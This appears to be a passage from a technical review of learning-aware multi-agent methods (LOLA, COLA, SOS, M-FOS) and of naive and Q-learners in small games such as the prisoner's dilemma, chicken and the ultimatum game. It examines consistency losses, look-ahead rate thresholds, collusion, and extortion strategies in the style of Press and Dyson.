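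Willi and colleagues measured this by sampling parameters at random and computing the consistency loss, the mismatch between the two sides of the consistency equations. The table gives a learning rate at which higher orders of HOLA still reduced the loss and one at which they no longer did. HOLA is order six in the first three games and order four in the others.

| Game | Lower α | HOLA | COLA | Higher α | HOLA | COLA |
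|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.3 | 0.66 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.5 | 12.35 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Spiralling | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.9 | 13.68 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Balduzzi | 0.05 | 1.03 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.1 | 20,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 0.15 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ultimatum | 0.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chicken | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
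| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 | 1 | 381 | 1.06 |

The ultimatum game is a one-shot bargaining game. Losses can be compared between methods at the same learning rate, but not between games, because their gradients differ in scale. The entries are plain values, although some captions in the paper describe them as logarithms. For example, in the tandem game at α = 1, each rider's LOLA step differs from its second-order step by 8. The squares of these two differences add up to 128, which is the loss printed for LOLA.

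The published thresholds for two games need correcting. Willi and colleagues put the threshold for the Balduzzi game at around 0.02, but their losses at α = 0.05 still fall as the order increases, from about 20 for LOLA to 1.03 for sixth-order LOLA. This is consistent with the calculated threshold of 0.071. For the spiralling game, they give a threshold between 0.1 and 0.4, well below the calculated 0.71. Several of the printed losses for that game at intermediate rates are nearly identical to those for the tandem game, so the two sets of results may have been mixed up.

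COLA's advantage is clearest in the three games with polynomial losses, where its mismatch is practically zero at every rate tested. In the other games, the policies are probabilities computed from log-odds, and COLA's networks have a more complicated function to learn. In these games, HOLA is usually more consistent than COLA below the threshold, and its mismatch in matching pennies at α = 1 is almost a thousand times smaller.

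As described earlier, COLA does worst in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, it has the most trouble at intermediate learning rates. Its loss is 0.06 at α = 0.05, rises to 0.70 at α = 0.1, and falls to 0.03 at α = 0.5 and 0.01 at α = 1. Willi and colleagues report the difficulty near 0.1 but don't explain it. Even at that rate, COLA's loss is lower than LOLA's (12) and fourth-order LOLA's (73).

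A low consistency loss seems to help learning at high rates, but it is not necessary for stable behaviour. In matching pennies at α = 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates, and across methods the more consistent updates tended to produce steadier losses. In chicken at α = 0.5, however, drivers trained with fourth-order LOLA still learned to swerve reliably, despite erratic updates and a consistency loss of 4,320.

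### Learners with different speeds

Among naive learners, which don't model other agents' learning, differences in learning rate can also change the outcome, even if the average rate stays the same.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 naive learners, each playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma against the whole population. A strategy again consists of p and q, the probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and after it defected. Strategies started at random, and each agent followed the gradient of its average payoff. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1/2 and raised the other agent's by 1. In one population, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average.

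The population with equal learning rates ended at always-defect, while the one with unequal rates approached generous tit-for-tat, which means almost always cooperating after the other player cooperates and, here, after about half of their defections. Members of the second population earned nearly as much as they would have from unconditional cooperation.

Cooperating raises an agent's payoff only against an opponent whose reciprocity, p − q, exceeds the cost-benefit ratio, here 1/2. Few agents in a random population are above that threshold, so at first everyone lowers both p and q. The fast learners soon defect almost always. Against them, a slow learner's p hardly matters, because the slow learner rarely gets to respond to cooperation. With the probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999, its q falls 999 times as fast as its p.

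In such a population, an agent with a learning rate of 0.01 that starts with q near 1 needs about 200 steps to bring q down to its minimum, while its p falls by only about 0.001. If its p was close to 1 when the fast learners collapsed, it stays close to 1, and the agent ends up near tit-for-tat. With equal learning rates, all agents go through the early phase at the same pace, and too few keep a high p.

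Once every q has reached its minimum, the surviving reciprocators can start a recovery. Let r be an agent's reciprocity and s its opponent's. With benefit b and cost c, the opponent's contribution to the gradient of the agent's p is proportional to

(bs − c)(1 + s)/(1 − rs)²

The denominator is small when both agents reciprocate strongly, because cooperation between them lasts for many rounds once it begins. For an agent with r = 0.9, an opponent with s = 0.9 contributes about 21 and a defector contributes −0.5, so one reciprocator outweighs about 42 defectors. For an agent that always defects, one reciprocator outweighs only about one and a half defectors. So a small group of reciprocators can keep raising p while the defectors around them still have no reason to change. As the group gets closer to tit-for-tat and more agents join it, the defectors' gradients turn positive too.

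With most agents now near tit-for-tat, forgiveness pays, and q rises until reciprocity has fallen back to 1/2, where the gradient is zero.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested when during learning the unequal rates mattered. Once every q had reached its minimum in the population with unequal rates, they gave all its members the same sufficiently low rate, and the population still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they did the reverse, switching the population with equal rates to unequal ones, it still ended in defection. So the distribution of p when every q reaches its minimum largely determines the outcome, and unequal rates help by preserving high values of p until then.

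### What is proved about these populations

The theorems cover parts of this process. Wolfe and Plotkin prove two conditions for a population in which every q is at its minimum, and both hold for any mix of positive learning rates.

If the average of (bs − c)(1 + s) over the population is positive, even an always-defecting agent gains by raising p. Every agent then moves to tit-for-tat if q stays at its minimum. In the full model, however, q rises before agents reach tit-for-tat, which makes them more forgiving.

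The condition for defection is stricter because it replaces each positive contribution in that average with the largest value it could have for any agent. If the average is still negative, the whole population ends at always-defect. This result needs no restriction on q.

Neither simulated population met the condition for defection or the condition for tit-for-tat when every q first reached its minimum. The equal-rate population met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The other population began to forgive before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the theorem doesn't cover its path to cooperation, and the only evidence for that path is the simulation.

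Two further results concern generous tit-for-tat itself. If all agents have the maximum p, it is the only distribution of strategies at which every agent's gradient for q is zero, as long as the cost-benefit ratio is below 0.998. But the population can leave this point. If all agents share one strategy whose reciprocity is below the cost-benefit ratio, and they also share a learning rate η with

ηb ≤ (1 − c/b)²

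they can never return. A rate of 0.2 satisfies this condition, since the right-hand side is 0.25. With unequal rates the agents separate at the first step, and the proof no longer applies.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested recovery in 500 simulations for each kind of population, with 250 agents and random disturbances. Agents with equal learning rates never regained the maximum p, but agents with unequal rates always did.

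Unequal learning rates don't guarantee cooperation. With 10 agents the results were mixed, and with 1,000 there was a sharp boundary between games that led to cooperation and games that led to defection. A wider spread of rates extended cooperation to games with a lower benefit for the same cost, but at some benefit-to-cost ratios no spread was enough. Small random disturbances to the updates also led a large population to cooperate, even with equal rates. An isolated pair of learners with the same kind of noise still defected, so these results don't carry over directly to the two-player games in which LOLA and its successors are usually tested.

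### Cooperation that depends on the rate and fades

Q-learners can also cooperate without modelling each other, but in their case the cooperation may be temporary. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff of each action, called its Q-value. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explores another. After playing action a, it updates

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + α(payoff + δ max Q)

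where δ is the discount factor and max Q is its highest current estimate. The learning rate α is now the weight on new information, not the length of a step along a gradient.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) studies Q-learners that cannot react to earlier rounds, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Two such agents can still cooperate indefinitely if both estimate that cooperating is better and neither explores, because they never update their estimates for defecting.

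Exploration eventually disturbs this. An agent that tries defecting earns more, and its update also adds the high value of returning to cooperation to its estimate for defecting, so it may start defecting regularly. The other agent then loses by cooperating and defects too, and both earn little. Their estimates for defecting fall, and if these drop below their estimates for cooperating, both agents return to cooperation. Each cycle lowers some of the inflated estimates, but further exploration can inflate them again.

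Xu and Zhao prove that if agents keep exploring with a small fixed probability, the share of time they spend away from mutual defection approaches zero as that probability approaches zero. Cooperation can still last a very long time. In their simulations of price competition, the time to reach equilibrium grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor.

The learning rate α affects the time to reach equilibrium in two ways. A lower α slows learning from real payoffs, which delays the equilibrium, but it also weakens the inflation caused by exploration, which brings the equilibrium closer. Xu and Zhao model the process as a random walk. If inflation is strong enough to push the walk away from equilibrium on average, the expected time grows exponentially with the distance. Otherwise, it grows only about linearly. In price competition with δ = 0.75, lowering α first lengthened the time,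 then shortened it sharply, and then lengthened it again. With δ = 0.5, lowering α only lengthened it.

The learning rate has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs here are scaled so that a lone cooperator gets 0 and mutual cooperation gives each agent 1. With δ = 0.99 and rare exploration, agents with α = 0.05 were still cooperating late in the simulations only if a lone defector gained no more than about 25 per cent over mutual cooperation. With α = 0.005, the limit was about 11 per cent. Even when the gain was 7 per cent, agents with the lower rate defected once the simulation ran long enough.

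In Wolfe and Plotkin's population of naive learners, agents cooperate because reciprocity makes cooperation worthwhile. These Q-learners have no memory, so they can't reciprocate, and they cooperate only while their estimates are wrong. Xu and Zhao show that the agents reach the equilibrium even without exploration if each agent updates its estimates for all its actions, using the payoff each action would have produced against the opponent's actual move.

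Their result requires exploration that doesn't become much rarer for actions with low estimates. Boltzmann exploration violates this condition because it chooses actions less often when their estimated values are lower. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) finds that agents exploring this way may not settle in the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier mathematical models predicted convergence within a few hundred steps, but the actual learners could begin to oscillate after millions of steps. Researchers who stop a simulation sooner could mistake a temporary phase for the final outcome.

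When agents remember past rounds, cooperation can be an equilibrium, so it no longer has to depend on mistaken estimates. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies agents that remember one round and links their cooperation to how stable the equilibria are under learning.

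## Do learning-aware agents reach prosocial outcomes?

Most of the evidence on whether learning-aware agents do well comes from self-play, where every agent in a game uses the same learning rule. In the experiments below, the agents have exact gradients unless stated otherwise. They maximise payoffs in every game except the tandem game, where they minimise losses.

### Cooperation in the repeated dilemma

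Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of LOLA agents and 50 pairs of naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the naive learners averaged −1.98.

Foerster and colleagues also put the probability of playing tit-for-tat at 81.0 per cent for LOLA agents and 20.8 per cent for naive learners. A fifth of the naive pairs can't have settled on mutual tit-for-tat, because the average payoff across all naive pairs would then have been at least −1.79. The payoffs are therefore the clearer evidence. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, LOLA's tit-for-tat probability fell to 66.4 per cent and its average payoff to −1.17.

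In 300 runs by Letcher and colleagues with a look-ahead rate of 1, SOS and LOLA agents both earned close to −1. Agents trained with naive learning, LookAhead, Consensus Optimisation or Symplectic Gradient Adjustment mostly defected. The last two methods correct the naive gradient to make learning more stable, but none of the four has a shaping term, so a more stable learning rule is evidently not enough for cooperation.

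CGD also lacks a shaping term, and its agents also defected in experiments by Willi and colleagues, even at a look-ahead rate of 1. The experiments used 10 runs per method. At the same rate, COLA agents came close to the best possible total payoff. Their strategy resembled tit-for-tat but was noisier, and Willi and colleagues don't count it as tit-for-tat.

That doesn't affect whether the outcome is prosocial, and a high total also rules out much exploitation in this game. The two agents' rewards add up to −2 in a round of mutual cooperation and −3 in a round where only one cooperates, so a pair can't stay near the best total while one agent regularly takes advantage of the other.

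At a look-ahead rate α of 0.03, every method in the COLA study ended in mutual defection. A calculation for Taylor LOLA suggests that this rate was too low. Suppose both agents start with all five cooperation probabilities at 1/2, store them as log-odds, and differentiate the discounted total payoff. An agent's own gradient then lowers its probability of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated, while the anticipation and shaping terms raise it. These two terms outweigh the agent's own gradient only if α is above about 0.28. At 0.03, they cancel only about a tenth of it.

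### Dividing ten dollars

The ultimatum game tests fairness more directly. One player, the proposer, has $10 and offers either a fair split of $5 each or an unfair one that keeps $8 and gives away $2. The other player, the responder, always accepts a fair offer but may reject an unfair one, and then both get nothing. Let f be the probability that the proposer makes a fair offer and a the probability that the responder accepts an unfair one. The expected payoffs are

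proposer: 5f + 8(1 − f)a

responder: 5f + 2(1 − f)a

Each player learns one number, the log-odds of its probability. Willi and colleagues ran each method 10 times. At a look-ahead rate of 0.2, all of them ended in the unfair split. At a high rate, COLA was the only method that found the fair split consistently, while LOLA, SOS, CGD and fourth-order LOLA did not. (A caption gives the high rate as 5, although the consistency results for this game stop at 1.1.)

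The payoffs lead naive learners to the unfair split. The proposer gains by becoming fairer only while 8a < 5, meaning that the responder accepts fewer than five-eighths of unfair offers. But the responder's gradient always points towards accepting, since $2 is better than nothing. Once a rises past 5/8, the proposer shifts towards unfair offers.

A responder that uses LOLA also counts the effect of its rejections on what the proposer learns. Start both probabilities at 1/2 and take the three terms of the responder's Taylor LOLA gradient, with positive values pointing towards accepting:

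- Its own gradient is 0.25.
- The anticipation term is −0.03125α. The responder expects slightly more fair offers after the proposer's next step, so its answer to unfair ones matters slightly less.
- The shaping term is −0.5α. Rejecting more often makes fairness more profitable for the proposer, and a fairer proposer is worth a lot to the responder.

They add up to

0.25(1 − 2.125α)

The responder therefore learns to reject unfair offers only if α is above about 0.47.

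Other starting points lower this threshold, but not by much. In general, the responder's LOLA gradient points towards rejecting only if

αf²(1 − f)(50 − 32a) > 2

The factors after α never exceed 7.41, which they approach when f is 2/3 and a is close to zero. So at any α below about 0.27, including the low rate of 0.2, a Taylor LOLA responder learns to accept more unfair offers wherever it starts. The same bound largely explains the other methods' results at 0.2, because SOS uses at most the full shaping term, CGD uses none, and the updates of COLA and higher-order LOLA point in almost the same direction as LOLA's when α is this small.

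At higher rates the outcome depends on where learning starts. The proposer also has a shaping term, because more unfair offers give the responder a stronger reason to learn to accept them. With both probabilities at 1/2, the proposer's gradient towards fairness is 0.25(1 − α), so both players first move towards the fair split when α is between 0.47 and 1. When α is above 1, the proposer at first moves towards unfair offers.

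With α = 1.1 and a responder that starts at a = 1/2, if f starts below about 0.27, the responder learns to accept and the proposer learns to be less fair, so they reach the unfair split. Willi and colleagues drew the starting log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, so about one run in six would begin with f that low. This fits LOLA sometimes failing to find the fair split, but it doesn't explain why COLA succeeds.

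SOS's alignment criterion keeps only about 22 per cent of the shaping term when play starts from f = a = 1/2, with α = 1.1 and the same settings as in the prisoner's dilemma. As a result, the responder learns to accept unfair offers at a point where a LOLA responder learns to reject them.

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) used a version of SOS in which each player chooses its own fraction of shaping. With this version, the responder can never learn to reject, because of the same alignment criterion that guards against arrogance in the tandem game. For a player with a single parameter, the criterion requires the SOS and LookAhead gradients to have the same sign, and the responder's LookAhead gradient always points towards accepting.

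Both splits pay $10 in total if accepted, so the ultimatum game tests only half of the definition of "prosocial", the requirement that neither player loses out to the other. The fair outcome is also an equilibrium because the responder threatens to reject unfair offers often enough to deter them, and carrying out that threat would cost both players money.

### Who swerves?

In Willi and colleagues' game of chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. With a look-ahead rate of 0.5, drivers using COLA, fourth-order LOLA, CGD or exact LOLA learned to swerve, while those using Taylor LOLA or SOS crashed.

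The tangent-line approximation accounts for Taylor LOLA's crash, as shown earlier. It is more surprising that SOS crashes, since its purpose is to prevent such behaviour. The cause is that Taylor LookAhead, the rule with which SOS must stay aligned, also exaggerates how far the other driver will give way. If both drivers start with a probability of swerving of 1/2, the LookAhead gradient towards swerving is

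12.25(1 − 6.25α)

Above α = 0.16, a LookAhead driver goes straight because it predicts that the other will swerve. SOS can limit the shaping term, but here the anticipation term alone is enough to move the driver towards a crash.

CGD drivers make no such mistake, even though CGD uses a local approximation too. Each driver responds to the step that the other actually takes under that approximation. From the same starting point, each driver's log-odds of swerving rise by

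12.25α/(1 + 6.25α)

which is positive at every α. A driver that expects the other to swerve a little more has less reason to swerve itself, but the two steps settle at a level where both still swerve more than before.

CGD therefore does well in chicken, where avoiding a crash requires a sensible forecast of the other driver's move, and badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation requires each agent to reward the other for cooperating. Because the games have different requirements, neither result is strong evidence of how "cooperative" the method is in general.

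In this version of Chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 0 each, and a driver who swerves alone gets −1 while the other gets 1, so the total is zero in both cases. Mutual swerving is fairer, but it isn't an equilibrium, because a driver who knows the other will swerve gains by going straight. The experiment mainly shows which methods avoid a crash, where both drivers go straight.

### Agents that can predict each other

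Hutter asked whether learning-aware agents could cooperate without repeated play. In his experiments the agents are transparent, so each can predict how the other will act towards it. To stop them from predicting each other's predictions forever, every agent must skip the prediction and simply act at least one time in a thousand.

An agent's policy has four parts: the probability s that it predicts its opponent before acting, the probability m that it cooperates when it doesn't predict, and the probabilities p and q that it cooperates after predicting cooperation or defection. If x₁ and x₂ are the agents' overall probabilities of cooperating, then

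x₁ = (1 − s₁)m₁ + s₁(q₁ + (p₁ − q₁)x₂)

This equation has the same form as the one for reactive strategies in the repeated game, except that a predicted move replaces the remembered one. Agent 1's reciprocity is now s₁(p₁ − q₁).

In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 10 and raises the other's by 30, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent's reciprocity, p − q, is above 1/3. The agents start with every probability close to 1/2, which makes p − q almost zero, and naive learners end up defecting.

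LOLA agents do much better. Hutter kept their real learning rate at 1, varied the look-ahead rate from 0.1 to 100, and ran 100 experiments of 1,000 steps at each setting. At look-ahead rates well below 1, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected. Cooperation peaked at a rate of about 3, where almost every pair cooperated. At higher rates, cooperation became less reliable but remained the most common outcome. Pairs of SOS agents gave much the same results.

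The agents cooperated without becoming identical. With both rates at 1, the higher-scoring agent in each pair averaged 29.19 and the other 28.74, close to the 30 that each would get from full cooperation. The higher-scoring agent rarely acted without predicting, but often defected when it did. The other agent was more forgiving and acted without predicting more often. Learning awareness kept the gap between them from growing, because an agent that forgave too much would have taught its opponent to defect.

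Hutter also started agents close to a policy that nearly always predicts the opponent's move and copies it. This policy's reciprocity was about 0.86, well above the threshold. Even naive learners cooperated for a few hundred steps. But a naive agent facing such an opponent gains by predicting less and by cooperating more often, including after it predicts a defection. Both changes make the agent less reciprocal, which weakens the opponent's reason to cooperate. Cooperation between naive learners then declined, while LOLA agents maintained it for all 1,000 steps.

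Transparency helped much less in chicken. Hutter's version gives both players 30 if they both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 40. Naive learners end up with one always swerving and the other always going straight. Small differences at the start decide which agent gets which role, so an agent averages 20 over many runs.

Exact LOLA made mutual swerving the most likely outcome at some intermediate look-ahead rates. But payoffs still averaged close to 20 at a rate of 3, which was the best choice overall. Exact SOS never differed significantly from naive learning. With the Taylor version of either method, both agents went straight when the look-ahead rate was high enough, which is the worst outcome for each.

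In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can get its opponent to cooperate by offering cooperation in return, but in chicken, each agent most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and only one can get that outcome. Repeated play eased this conflict somewhat. When Hutter replaced prediction with one round of memory, LOLA and SOS agents swerved together more often over a wide range of look-ahead rates.

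### When there is more than one good outcome

Most of the standard games have one obvious prosocial outcome, which makes "prosocial" look simpler than it is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game without one. Two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

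Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player, 2 against 1. Choosing by a shared coin toss would give the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product of payoffs, another common standard of fairness. A high total with no player exploited reasonably describes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't determine which concert the players should attend.

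LOLA doesn't settle it either. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of exact LOLA agents on a repeated version of the game. Agents that had trained together coordinated well, but different training runs reached different outcomes. Many pairs made up of agents from separate runs failed to coordinate, even though all the agents had used the same method. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, agents from separate runs cooperated.

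A good score in self-play can thus depend on a convention that the two agents happened to develop together. This matters if different companies train agents that later interact, the situation Stastny and colleagues consider. They propose agents that accept several standards of fairness and switch between them when the opponent seems to follow a different one. These agents coordinated better, but they tended to end up with the outcome their less flexible opponents preferred.

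### One look-ahead rate for every game?

Willi and colleagues conclude that COLA tends to find prosocial solutions. Their results in the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and chicken support this at high look-ahead rates, but in the tandem game COLA agents end up worse off than naive ones. Shaping helps when each agent's attempt to influence the other rewards cooperation or deters unfairness, but it hurts when each tries to make the other back down.

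For Taylor LOLA, a look-ahead rate that works in one game can be disastrous in another. The table gives approximate thresholds for equal learning and look-ahead rates. For the three games with probabilities, it shows how the first step changes if every probability starts at 1/2.

| Game | What happens above the threshold | Threshold for α |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Both drivers begin to move towards going straight | 0.08 |
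| Tandem | Learning diverges | 0.25 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Agents begin to cooperate more after the opponent cooperates | 0.28 |
| Ultimatum | The responder begins to reject more unfair offers | 0.47 |

At α = 0.5, Taylor LOLA agents initially move towards reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma and towards resisting unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but they move towards a crash in chicken and diverge in the tandem game. At α = 0.05, they avoid the crash and the divergence but initially move towards defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the unfair split in the ultimatum game.

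The thresholds depend on the units of payoff. Doubling every payoff in a game would double the agents' own gradients but quadruple the anticipation and shaping terms, so each threshold would halve. One could therefore choose payoff scales at which a single rate worked in all three games with probabilities, but choosing them requires knowing in advance whether each game needs strong or weak shaping. Exact LOLA and COLA have an advantage over the Taylor version because they avoid the crash in chicken without rescaling.

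All these games are very small, with at most five parameters per player, and the COLA experiments used only 10 runs per method. Exact gradients also remove much of the difficulty that agents face in larger games. Lee and colleagues tested LOLA agents that learned from sampled play and had to model each other from observed actions. In self-play at chicken, these agents did worse than naive learners.

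## Why does awareness lead to cooperation in some pairings and exploitation in others?

When two agents use different learning rules, the more aware one often gains more. Foerster and colleagues tested several such pairings in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. The table gives payoffs per round, with the row agent's first. Agents maximise payoffs throughout this section. Unless stated otherwise, mutual cooperation earns each agent −1 and mutual defection −2.

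| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent gains 0.71 per round by using LOLA instead of naive learning when its opponent is a naive learner, and 0.50 when its opponent uses LOLA. A naive learner also benefits from facing a LOLA agent, since it would earn only −1.99 against another naive learner, but it scores 0.26 less than the LOLA agent. Their scores can differ only because of rounds in which one agent cooperates alone, and each such round puts the defector 3 points ahead. The naive learner's share of rounds as the lone cooperator is therefore about 9 percentage points higher than the LOLA agent's (counting later rounds for less, as the payoffs do).

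### Is LOLA an equilibrium among learning rules?

Foerster and colleagues suggest that if agents could choose among local, gradient-based learning rules, two LOLA agents would be in a stable equilibrium. The table supports this for the rules it covers. Against a LOLA opponent, an agent earns −1.04 with LOLA, −1.17 with second-order LOLA and −1.54 with naive learning, so it has no reason to switch from LOLA.

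Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proof. The table has no entry for two second-order agents, and if such a pair earned more than −1.14 each, second-order LOLA would also be an equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues also left open whether an opponent that searches more widely than a gradient learner could exploit LOLA.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that trains a neural network to choose the agent's policy before each of the opponent's learning steps. The network trains on many complete learning runs of 100 steps each, and learns which sequences of policies bring the agent the highest total payoff over a run.

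When M-FOS played LOLA, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA averaged −2.09, less than LOLA would have earned by always defecting. Two LOLA agents earned −1.09 each in the same experiments, so an agent facing LOLA gains 0.36 by switching to M-FOS, and two LOLA agents are not in equilibrium if M-FOS is available. However, the comparison favours M-FOS, which was trained against LOLA beforehand, while LOLA started afresh in every run.

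Lu and colleagues also repeated the pairing of LOLA with a naive learner. LOLA scored −1.30 and the naive learner −1.52, close to the original scores. Their total, −2.82, is the same as for M-FOS and LOLA. In this game the total depends only on how often the agents cooperate, so the two pairs cooperate equally often. But LOLA gets only 0.22 more than the naive learner, while M-FOS gets 1.36 more than LOLA.

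### How extortion works

An agent can profit from another's cooperation without putting an end to it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered fixed strategies that impose a linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. They guarantee that the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is χ times the opponent's gain:

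s₁ + 2 = χ(s₂ + 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the long-run scores of the extortioner and its opponent, and χ is the extortion factor. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, where χ = 1.

The simplest extortioner never cooperates after the opponent defects. After the opponent cooperates, it cooperates with probability

p = (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1)

To see why this works, treat cooperation as a gift again, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. If the opponent cooperates at rate x, the extortioner cooperates at rate px. Their gains over mutual defection are

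extortioner: 2x − px = (2 − p)x

opponent: 2px − x = (2p − 1)x

The ratio between the gains depends only on p, which the extortioner controls. The table shows the scores when the opponent always cooperates.

| Extortion factor χ | p | Extortioner's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| 10 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −1.86 |

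A naive learner learns to cooperate with the extortioner because its gain, (2p − 1)x, grows with its own rate of cooperation whenever p is above 1/2. Wolfe and Plotkin's formula gives the same threshold for reciprocity, and p is above it for every extortioner of this kind. With χ = 3, the learner can raise its score from −2 to −1.57 by always cooperating, and no other strategy scores higher against that fixed opponent. The learner gains less from cooperating when χ is larger.

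Press and Dyson's simulations suggest that a gradient learner gives in to every extortionate strategy, though they did not prove it. They used payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and an extortion factor of 5. Ten learners that adjusted some parts of their strategies faster than others all ended up cooperating fully, which earns the extortioner 3.94 and the learner 1.59. Learners in many more trials did the same.

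The naive learner treats the extortioner's strategy as fixed when it may not be. Press and Dyson contrast it with a player that has a "theory of mind", meaning that it recognises that the extortioner might change its strategy in response. This player can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of better terms. The dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game with the extortioner as the proposer. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner is no longer monitoring the game and will never change its strategy.

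M-FOS learned extortion without being given the formula. Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that saw each new M-FOS policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS earned −0.71, about what a strategy with an extortion factor of 3 earns against an opponent that always cooperates. The possible payoffs against its policy lay close to a straight line, as Press and Dyson's theory predicts. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers did not expect this result or the earlier emergence of tit-for-tat among LOLA agents.

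Naive learners did even worse against M-FOS. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. Since the learner took only one gradient step at a time, it was still cooperating when M-FOS defected. M-FOS earned −0.51 and the learner −2.14, which is below the −2 a player can guarantee itself by defecting.

### How two extortioners come to cooperate

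Meulemans and colleagues explain why agents that extort naive learners can still cooperate with each other. They add 2 to every payoff, so mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. Each agent has five cooperation probabilities, as in the LOLA experiments, and uses exact gradients.

Meulemans and colleagues first trained an aware agent against naive learners that started from random policies. The agent kept its policy fixed while its opponent took a series of learning steps, then adjusted the policy to maximise its total payoff over the series. It learned to extort its opponents, even when it started by always defecting. The researchers then fitted Press and Dyson's formula to the policies from 64 runs. The formula described these policies well, but not 64 random ones. An exact match was unlikely because the aware agent also collects payoffs while its opponent is still learning,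 so it benefits from teaching quickly.

Two of these extortioners then trained against each other. Neither changes its policy during the games that the other observes, so neither can shape the other's learning. Each agent's gradient is therefore the gradient of its own payoff against the other's current policy. In 32 runs, this training typically turned the extortionate policies into cooperative ones.

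The simple extortioner described above shows how this can happen. Let both agents start with χ = 3, so that each cooperates with probability p = 5/7 after the other cooperates and q = 0 after it defects. At first they are stuck in mutual defection. But each has a reciprocity, p − q, of 5/7, so each would gain if it cooperated more. Each agent's gradient first raises q, which makes it more forgiving, and then raises p as well. If the agents remain identical and take small steps, the quantity

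(1 − p)² + q²

stays constant. They therefore finish at p = 1 and q = 2/7, where they always cooperate. Their reciprocity never falls below about 0.6, so cooperating keeps paying along the whole path.

Greedier extortioners may not reach full cooperation. In this simplified model, if χ is above about 4.6, the agents' reciprocity drops to 1/2 before they do, and learning stops. With χ = 10, each ends up cooperating only about 16 per cent of the time.

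### Why the mix of opponents matters

Aware agents that follow ordinary gradients when they meet can't learn to reciprocate from each other alone. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training aware agents in groups with and without naive agents. The aware agents learned to cooperate with each other in the mixed groups but remained in mutual defection in the groups without naive agents.

An agent in a mixed group uses the same policy against naive learners and learning-aware opponents. It gains by reciprocating with naive learners, because this teaches them to cooperate. Aware opponents reciprocate and don't give in to extortion during play, so the agent gains by cooperating with them more than an extortioner would. Together, these incentives lead to a policy that is reciprocal but no longer withholds cooperation from other aware agents.

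Always defecting is not an equilibrium in such a group. An agent that always defects can do better by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its opponent cooperated, since this rewards a naive learner for cooperating. In eight runs that started very close to always-defect, the agents quickly learned to shape naive learners and only later to cooperate with each other. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster. Agents that started from tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

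Meulemans and colleagues then replaced the five probabilities with recurrent neural networks, which can remember earlier games. The agents learned from sampled play, using a new gradient estimator called COALA-PG, and had to infer what kind of agent an opponent was from its behaviour. Three quarters of their training opponents were naive. In five runs, the aware agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, but aware agents trained without naive opponents did not cooperate. Lee and colleagues reproduced the extortion in a separate test with only naive opponents, where the aware agent earned about 1.4, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

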